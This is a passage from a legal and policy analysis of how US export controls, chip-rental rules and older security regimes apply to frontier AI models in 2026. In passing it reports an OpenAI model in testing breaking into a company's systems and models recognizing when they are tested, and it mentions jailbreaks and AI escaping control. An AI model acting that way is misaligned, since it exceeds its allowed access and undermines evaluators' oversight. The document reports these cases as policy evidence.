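| Copies the weights to a server in Germany | The whole model | Yes |
| Gives the weights to a foreign employee in California | The whole model | Probably, unless weights count as object code |
| Answers a German user's question about a recipe | Text unrelated to any controlled item | Very unlikely |
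| Gives a German user technical information that the rules already control | Controlled information | Arguably, but only for that answer |
| Answers millions of questions that a rival uses to train its own model | Text that conveys some of the model's ability | Disputed |

The situation in the row about employees is difficult for the government because Commerce's rules say that giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. If courts accepted Mark and Scher's comparison of weights to object code, Anthropic could show its weights to a Canadian employee in California without a licence, though it would still need one to send them to Canada if they were controlled.

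Rozenshtein suggests treating particular answers as exports. If a model gives a foreign user the technical information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the company has arguably exported that information, just as an engineer would by emailing it. This is the government's best legal argument, because it doesn't require pretending that the user received the model. But it would support a ban only on dangerous answers, not on all use. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

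The last row describes distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to Claude. Commerce could argue that enough answers amount to a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. That argument works for a foreign student in Boston but less well for a laboratory in Beijing, because sending object code out of the country is an export. Still, distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so it is a poor reason to treat a single question from a tourist as an export.

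The exemption for published software might also have protected Fable, though not Mythos. Harvard Law Review argues that Anthropic could plausibly have used it because so many people had access to Fable. The government could hardly object that Anthropic had published only access to Fable, and not the model itself, while insisting that the two were the same thing. On that view, Anthropic had been giving Fable to the public since June 9.

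Commerce's case for controlling access to hosted models is stronger as policy than as a reading of its rules. A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a network doesn't need a model's weights if it can use the hosted model to do it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the capability crosses the border even though the technology stays in the United States. A law that controls only the weights may therefore miss most of the danger. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it doesn't show that Congress already has. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act that January because its supporters thought new authority was necessary.

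Other laws would not have solved the problem neatly. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on emergency powers over "transactions", a broader category than exports. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead use 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, and publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so other developers would know whether their models came close to matching them. Listing a model this way would still leave open whether letting someone use it counts as exporting it.

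### Renting chips in foreign data centres

Commerce returned to regulating computing power in November 2026 with a rule on remote access. The rule took effect on the 19th and formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights. Under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, official texts now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The rule's term "advanced SI model" therefore means an advanced AI model and doesn't imply that the model is more intelligent than people.

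The main restriction concerns companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide such companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

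A frontier developer uses far more than 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in the old rule on weights. The low threshold makes more sense as a control on the use of models as well as their training, since several hundred chips can run a capable model for many people. It also makes the rule harder to evade. A customer might rent a few hundred chips in each of ten places to stay below the limit, but Commerce adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that work as one.

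If a Malaysian data centre owns 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips total about 7.9 million TPP and the main restriction doesn't apply. If the company rents another 300, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the data centre must get a licence even though it bought the chips years ago and hasn't moved them. For chips supplied from now on, the exporter must warn the data centre about this requirement in advance. The exporter must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre won't provide it, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review (2026).

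The rule can apply even when chips are rented to a company from an unrestricted country, if that company uses them to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. So Commerce has partly returned to controlling access to models, but this time only for certain customers and only through the foreign data centres where the models run.

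The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Commerce thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. A supplier would therefore need a licence to send new chips to the Malaysian data centre, even if the data centre had no Chinese customers. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send Commerce monthly reports on what they shipped and to whom. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

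### The break with the cloud guidance

Commerce treats the chip as the controlled item and large rentals to Chinese companies as a use of it that needs permission. This does not quite reverse its old advice that renting out computing power is not an export. The legal basis is firmer than the one for the June letter, because the chips are sent abroad, while Fable's weights stayed in the United States. For a data centre in Malaysia, though, the effect is much the same as if Commerce had declared the rental itself an export.

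Commerce's claim about its October 2023 rule applies to data centres where a restricted company used more than half the computing power. Commerce advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A company that followed the published advice on cloud services in good faith may now have to decide whether to report a violation it had no reason to think it was committing.

The new restriction brings the rules on renting chips closer to the rules on buying them, because large rentals now get the same case-by-case review as some chip sales to China. Commerce had eased its policy on those sales in January 2026, when it agreed to case-by-case review in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and show that their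 customers could keep unauthorized people from using them remotely.

The restriction applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a data centre in Virginia that bought its chips from an American supplier and rents them to a Chinese company. American officials can inspect that data centre, and a court can order it to cut off a customer, which may be a sensible reason to treat it differently from one abroad. But the Chinese company could train the same model in either.

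Commerce did not state in the rule whether it still believes that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, and it did not settle the question when it withdrew the June letter.

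## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

A defender of the recent controls on AI can point out that the government has restricted dangerous technologies under national-security law since the 1940s. That record supports doing the same for frontier AI only if six premises hold:

1. Officials can define the dangerous thing and find it.
2. Foreign rivals and criminals can't soon get it elsewhere.
3. The ordinary steps for making a rule would do harm, by causing delay or revealing secrets.
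4. A company that the control affects can contest the decision.
5. Officials can learn enough about the costs to correct a mistake.
6. Someone has both the power to end the control and a reason to do it.

None of the older regimes satisfies all six:

| Premise | Encryption exports | Restricted Data | Select agents | Foreign investment review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define and find it | Key length was clear, but copies were hard to trace | Clear for weapon designs, very broad for nuclear energy | Mostly, except for new organisms | The deal is easy to find, the danger less so |
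| Not soon available elsewhere | Doubtful in 1996, false by 1999 | True of bomb designs for decades | True of smallpox, not of anthrax | Depends on the company |
| Ordinary steps would do harm | For secret assessments of foreign products | For a new weapon design | Rarely | For intelligence about a buyer |
| Company can contest it | Barely | Mostly inside the Energy Department | Yes, in court | On procedure, not on the danger |
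| Costs are known | Estimates varied enormously | No full estimate | Best estimate, without lost research | No full estimate |
| Someone can and will end it | After years of pressure from exporters | Officials can, but gain little by it | Regular reviews, often late | Deadlines end reviews, but conditions can last for years |

### Defining the danger and finding it

A microbiologist can tell whether a vial contains plague bacteria, and anyone can read the length of an encryption key in a product's specifications. For AI, the Diffusion Rule instead defined the models it covered by the amount of computing used to train them, and President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews defines them by what they can do in tests.

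| Definition | Who can check it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named pathogen | Any competent laboratory | On identifying a sample | Misses anything new |
| Key length | Anyone | Before the sale | Ignores other flaws, and computers get faster |
| Training computation | The developer | Before training | A poor guide to ability |
| Measured capability | Testers with access to the model | After training | The result depends on the test |

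Key length worked fairly well as a basis for encryption controls because it determines how long it takes to try every key, but training computation doesn't determine an AI model's ability in the same way. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, less than one-eightieth as many. Kimi scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of overall capability and Grok scored 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch calls its figure for Grok speculative, but even a quarter of it would exceed the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26.

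Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to cover Kimi would also cover the original GPT-4, a much weaker model that is more than three years old. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in 2023, more than three times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi, and GPT-4 scores only 126.

Tests measure a model's ability directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the most detailed tests for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, which range from those suited to a technically minded novice to those that need ten years' experience. AISI also has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

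But the score depends on how much computing the testers allow. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers limit how many a model may use. According to The Decoder, a news site, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. If the law required a licence for models that can do a full working day of hacking, whether GPT-5.3 Codex needed one would depend on the tester's token limit.

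Rosen and Covino add in *After Mythos*, a policy playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and that existing methods can't adequately measure how well safeguards work. This measurement gap is serious because the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 was about its safeguards.

A measured capability is still the best trigger for a restriction, because it indicates the danger most directly. Training computation can be an easy way to choose which models to test. The threshold for testing can then be low, because an old model like GPT-4 that exceeds it would only have to be tested.

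The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, so that inspectors can check serial numbers and visit warehouses. A hosted model has no physical chokepoint, and customers can sign up with an e-mail address and disguise their location. This is a good objection to sorting users by nationality, but a weaker one to controlling the model itself. Unlike plague bacteria, a hosted model can be switched off worldwide within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable.

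Theft of model weights is harder to detect than theft of vials, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, where an inventory will still find them. Rosen and Covino want the government to develop security standards for data centres and the National Security Agency (NSA) to help consenting developers detect intruders. These measures resemble the locks, alarms and staff checks in the select agent rules. Such measures should be easier to apply to AI, because far fewer companies hold frontier weights than laboratories hold select agents.

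Rosen and Covino also warn that companies typically use their most advanced models internally before or instead of releasing them. The government's testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies plan to release, so officials may never examine the most capable ones.

Congress wrote none of the older statutes with AI in mind, and stretching them to cover it produces strange results. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI ranked the Defense Production Act first among the government's existing powers, export controls second and the select agent programme last. It expected officials to find new uses for export controls soon. The health department could have used the select agent programme only by treating its duty to keep pathogens from terrorists as a power over software that might help make those pathogens. Using the Atomic Energy Act would have required the Energy Department to declare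 that models failing its safety criteria could probably derive nuclear secrets on their own.

The institute doubted that officials would try either, and its forecast has held up well, since Commerce has extended export controls to models. But the forecast covered only which powers officials might use, and the June letter shows that a power can be easy to use and still fit the problem badly.

### How soon others catch up

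Restricting a closed model achieves little if foreigners can soon download an equally capable one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag seems longer for hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October.

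AISI's range comes from two kinds of test of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but got only as far on the simulated network as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI cautions that we can't infer other abilities from these results, so we can't use them to judge how far open models trail in biology, for example.

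The gap may not be closing. AISI found a smaller gap than in 2025, when it measured six to ten months in internal tests. But Epoch's figure for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and its latest figure for hacking is near the top of AISI's range. The real gap may also be wider than measured, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

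An open model may take longer to match a closed one that suddenly jumps ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. AISI says its own results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

On this evidence AI is much closer to encryption than to the hydrogen bomb, which few countries managed to copy. A lag of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, when people who defend computer systems can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

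Delay helps only if defenders can use the time, though, and the June letter interrupted their access to Fable and Mythos too. The delay also ends once an open model matches Fable, because requiring a licence for Fable then no longer keeps that ability from anyone.

The argument for control is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights. A company can fix a hosted model, ban a customer or withdraw the model, but AISI points out that it permanently loses these options once other people have the weights. Yet the Commerce Department's export rules generally exempt published software, so the government has the least power over the releases that are hardest to reverse. An American licence requirement also cannot stop Z.ai from publishing its next model.

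*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, criticises the debate for concentrating on closed models and neglecting the tools and skill of the people using them. It cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and custom software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. Denying the group only the newest model would not have stopped the operation.

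### Speed and secrecy

Mark and Scher think that the ordinary rulemaking process is too slow for AI. The White House's regulatory office, OIRA, can take 90 days for each of its two reviews, and the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment in between, or longer for a complex rule. Together these steps can take about 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions also needs a separate clearance, which Mark and Scher say can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

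Eight months is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. If Commerce had proposed an ordinary rule about Fable on the day of its release, an open model might have matched Fable before the rule took effect. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing and research classification from the usual requirements.

An agency can't write a new rule for each model, but it can take eight months to settle general criteria and then apply them to a new model in days. The select agent rules work much like this. Their general requirements were already in place, so the health department could list the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus within weeks.

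The law also already lets agencies issue rules in an emergency without advance notice or public comment. Mark and Scher cite a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' licences, which aviation officials issued this way in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that waiting for comments would have left a security risk in place. But agencies can't use this exception for everything. A trial judge later blocked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's mask requirement for travellers because the agency had misused it.

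There are good reasons to keep some facts secret, but not others. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to pass. Neither risk justifies hiding how capable a model must be before the government restricts it. The June order on voluntary reviews has a classified threshold, whereas European law, as RUSI notes, lets officials evaluate general-purpose models on a published statutory basis. The government has even less reason to withhold evidence of a fault from the developer, who has to fix it.

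*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a faster procedure under a new statute. A security agency would examine every frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order, followed by a written decision within 30 days.

The agency would already know the model, so it would need to check only the new claim in the 72 hours, which would be too short to study an unfamiliar model properly. Rasser would build on Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations. But the center has only about 30 staff, and he doubts it could do the job without much more money.

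### Contesting a decision

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the June letter by rule-of-law standards: people should know the rules in advance and be able to adjust to them, and officials should act only with clear authority and treat like cases alike. Cato thought the government had failed to meet any of these standards. The R Street Institute also criticized the government's inconsistency, because Commerce had left comparable models alone.

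A developer in that position might have a weak constitutional claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village demanded rights over a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue because there seemed to be no rational basis for the difference. Mark and Scher think a court is very unlikely to overturn the refusal of an AI licence on this ground, but they still advise regulators to document their reasons for treating one developer differently.

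Mark and Scher also want licences to expire unless the developer renews them, so that the government isn't committed indefinitely. But this could weaken a developer's right to a hearing. In *Board of Regents v. Roth*, their leading case, a university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because his entitlement to the job had ended with the contract. A fairer law would keep an AI licence in force until the agency had given reasons for ending it and heard the developer's reply.

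Companies may not use even good legal rights. RUSI points out that, without common standards, each developer has to negotiate alone with a government that can also offer it valuable contracts. Anthropic is not known to have sued over the June letter. Rasser proposes putting the burden of proof on the government and letting an order lapse if officials miss a deadline, so that a company could get its product back without suing.

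### Counting the costs

Officials could measure the losses from restricting a hosted model better than those from most older controls, because the developer knows how many customers it has cut off and how much they were paying. Nobody has comparable records of the research that scientists abandoned because of the select agent rules. Losses to customers who have built products around the model are harder to measure. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June letter, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business.

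Nobody seems to have published a full estimate for the June shutdown. If the shutdown cost $500 million and officials feared a cyberattack that would do $50 billion of damage, it was worth the cost only if it lowered the chance of that attack by at least one percentage point. Commerce could have set out its assumptions this way afterward without revealing the jailbreak.

The harms over several years are more speculative. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign employees from models would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on. The R Street Institute argues that the letter gives other countries a strong reason to develop their own AI. RUSI describes several such national efforts, including a British plan for a national frontier model.

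Some of this would have happened anyway. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, four months before the letter. Foreign customers also had a financial reason to switch. A long hacking test on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But if a control does push foreign customers towards open models, it would harm security as well as business, because those customers would be leaving systems that a developer can monitor for systems that nobody can.

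Rasser thinks a predictable review could help American sales abroad. His example is FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, which helped federal agencies adopt them faster. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those agencies were relying on their own government's judgement, while foreign buyers would have to trust the US government's.

The government can also correct some mistakes more easily than others. Commerce could restore users' access to Fable, but it couldn't recall weights that a developer had published too soon. This difference resembles the "disparity of risk" that Judge Warren described in the hydrogen bomb case. It is a good reason to hold a model back briefly while someone tests it, but not to ban it for long.

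### Who would end the control

Three days after the June shutdown, Rozenshtein predicted that the government would want a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. The controls ended within three weeks. That is encouraging, but the pressure on the government came from Anthropic's size and its number of users. A university or start-up with a restricted model would have far less influence.

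The R Street Institute also objects that once one administration has shown how to use such an order, any later one can use it against whichever company becomes inconvenient. Commerce's open-ended right to reimpose these controls supports that objection.

RUSI fears that treating AI as an existential threat will shift decisions from open politics to a small group of security officials. Those officials hear far more about dangers than about the customers companies lose, so they have little incentive to lift controls. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had similarly little reason to question nuclear secrecy.

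Rasser would require his proposed agency to seek renewal from Congress and have the Government Accountability Office audit it. An expiry date is a sensible precaution, but presidents have used emergency powers to keep export controls in force after the statutes expired. An AI law would need to bar officials from continuing an expired restriction under a different statute.

### Conditions, expiry dates and published criteria

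Rasser's proposal would give the government choices between doing nothing and withdrawing a model:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Conditions on release, narrower access and fuller records of use |
| A dangerous ability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer reduces the risk |
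| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Foreign investment review is good evidence for this approach, because CFIUS can often attach conditions to a purchase instead of seeking a ban. But the U.S. Steel agreement shows that a company that badly wants approval will accept conditions that have little to do with security. An AI agency should therefore have to explain in writing how each condition reduces a danger it has found.

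The encryption controls show why an AI law should require officials to consider what is available elsewhere, a duty that President Clinton suspended for encryption. Rosen and Covino want intelligence officials to track foreign AI, with their measurements tied to predetermined responses such as tighter export controls. Officials could use the same measurements to loosen controls. For example, if an open-weight model matched a restricted one in AISI's tests, the restriction could end within 30 days unless officials showed that the restriction still did some good.

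An AI law could take public criteria, physical security requirements and the right to appeal to a court from the select agent rules. It would also need a firmer timetable for reviews. The latest pathogen review took more than four years, and an AI review of that length would outlast several generations of models.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the process if the government is going to decide whether models can be available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Such a system could still be unfair to small developers, which can't afford a lengthy review as easily as a large company like Anthropic can.

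### Secret research and built-in switches

Precedent gives the least support to making AI research secret from the moment it exists. Mark and Scher don't call classification a priority, but they think it is a sound policy and offer the Atomic Energy Act as a model. They argue that governments usually act after a disaster. For example, the United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But if AI escaped human control, the resulting disaster might leave no chance to act afterwards. They also note that nine countries have nuclear weapons but no terrorist group is publicly known to have one.

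Scarce uranium may have done more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher accept that building a bomb takes materials the public can't get, whereas AI developers may need nothing so scarce. For now, though, a frontier developer needs many advanced chips, so the nuclear precedent supports controlling chips more than it supports classifying ideas. Dangerous research is also much harder to separate from the rest in AI, because a bomb design is useful for making bombs, while a cheaper way to train a model works equally well for a medical assistant and a hacking tool.

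Secrecy would also be hard to enforce. Mark and Scher describe how secret military documents leaked by Jack Teixeira spread through online chat rooms in 2023, and they expect AI research to be even harder to contain. The physicists who voluntarily withheld selected papers in 1940 set a better example. Developers could hold back a particular result for a fixed period while others prepared for it, without making a whole field secret.

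Congress has also considered having developers build a control into their AI systems. In July 2026 an OpenAI model in testing broke into a technology company's systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order frontier developers to install a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

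A statute would be a better basis for shutting down a model than a disputed reading of the export rules. But the weak encryption that programmers added to satisfy the government was still exposing Americans to attack 15 years after the law stopped requiring it. A legally required shutdown mechanism could also become a target for attackers, especially if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can already switch off a hosted model, and no switch will disable copies that other people have downloaded. The law would do more good by settling who can order a shutdown, what evidence they need and how long it can last than by requiring a switch.
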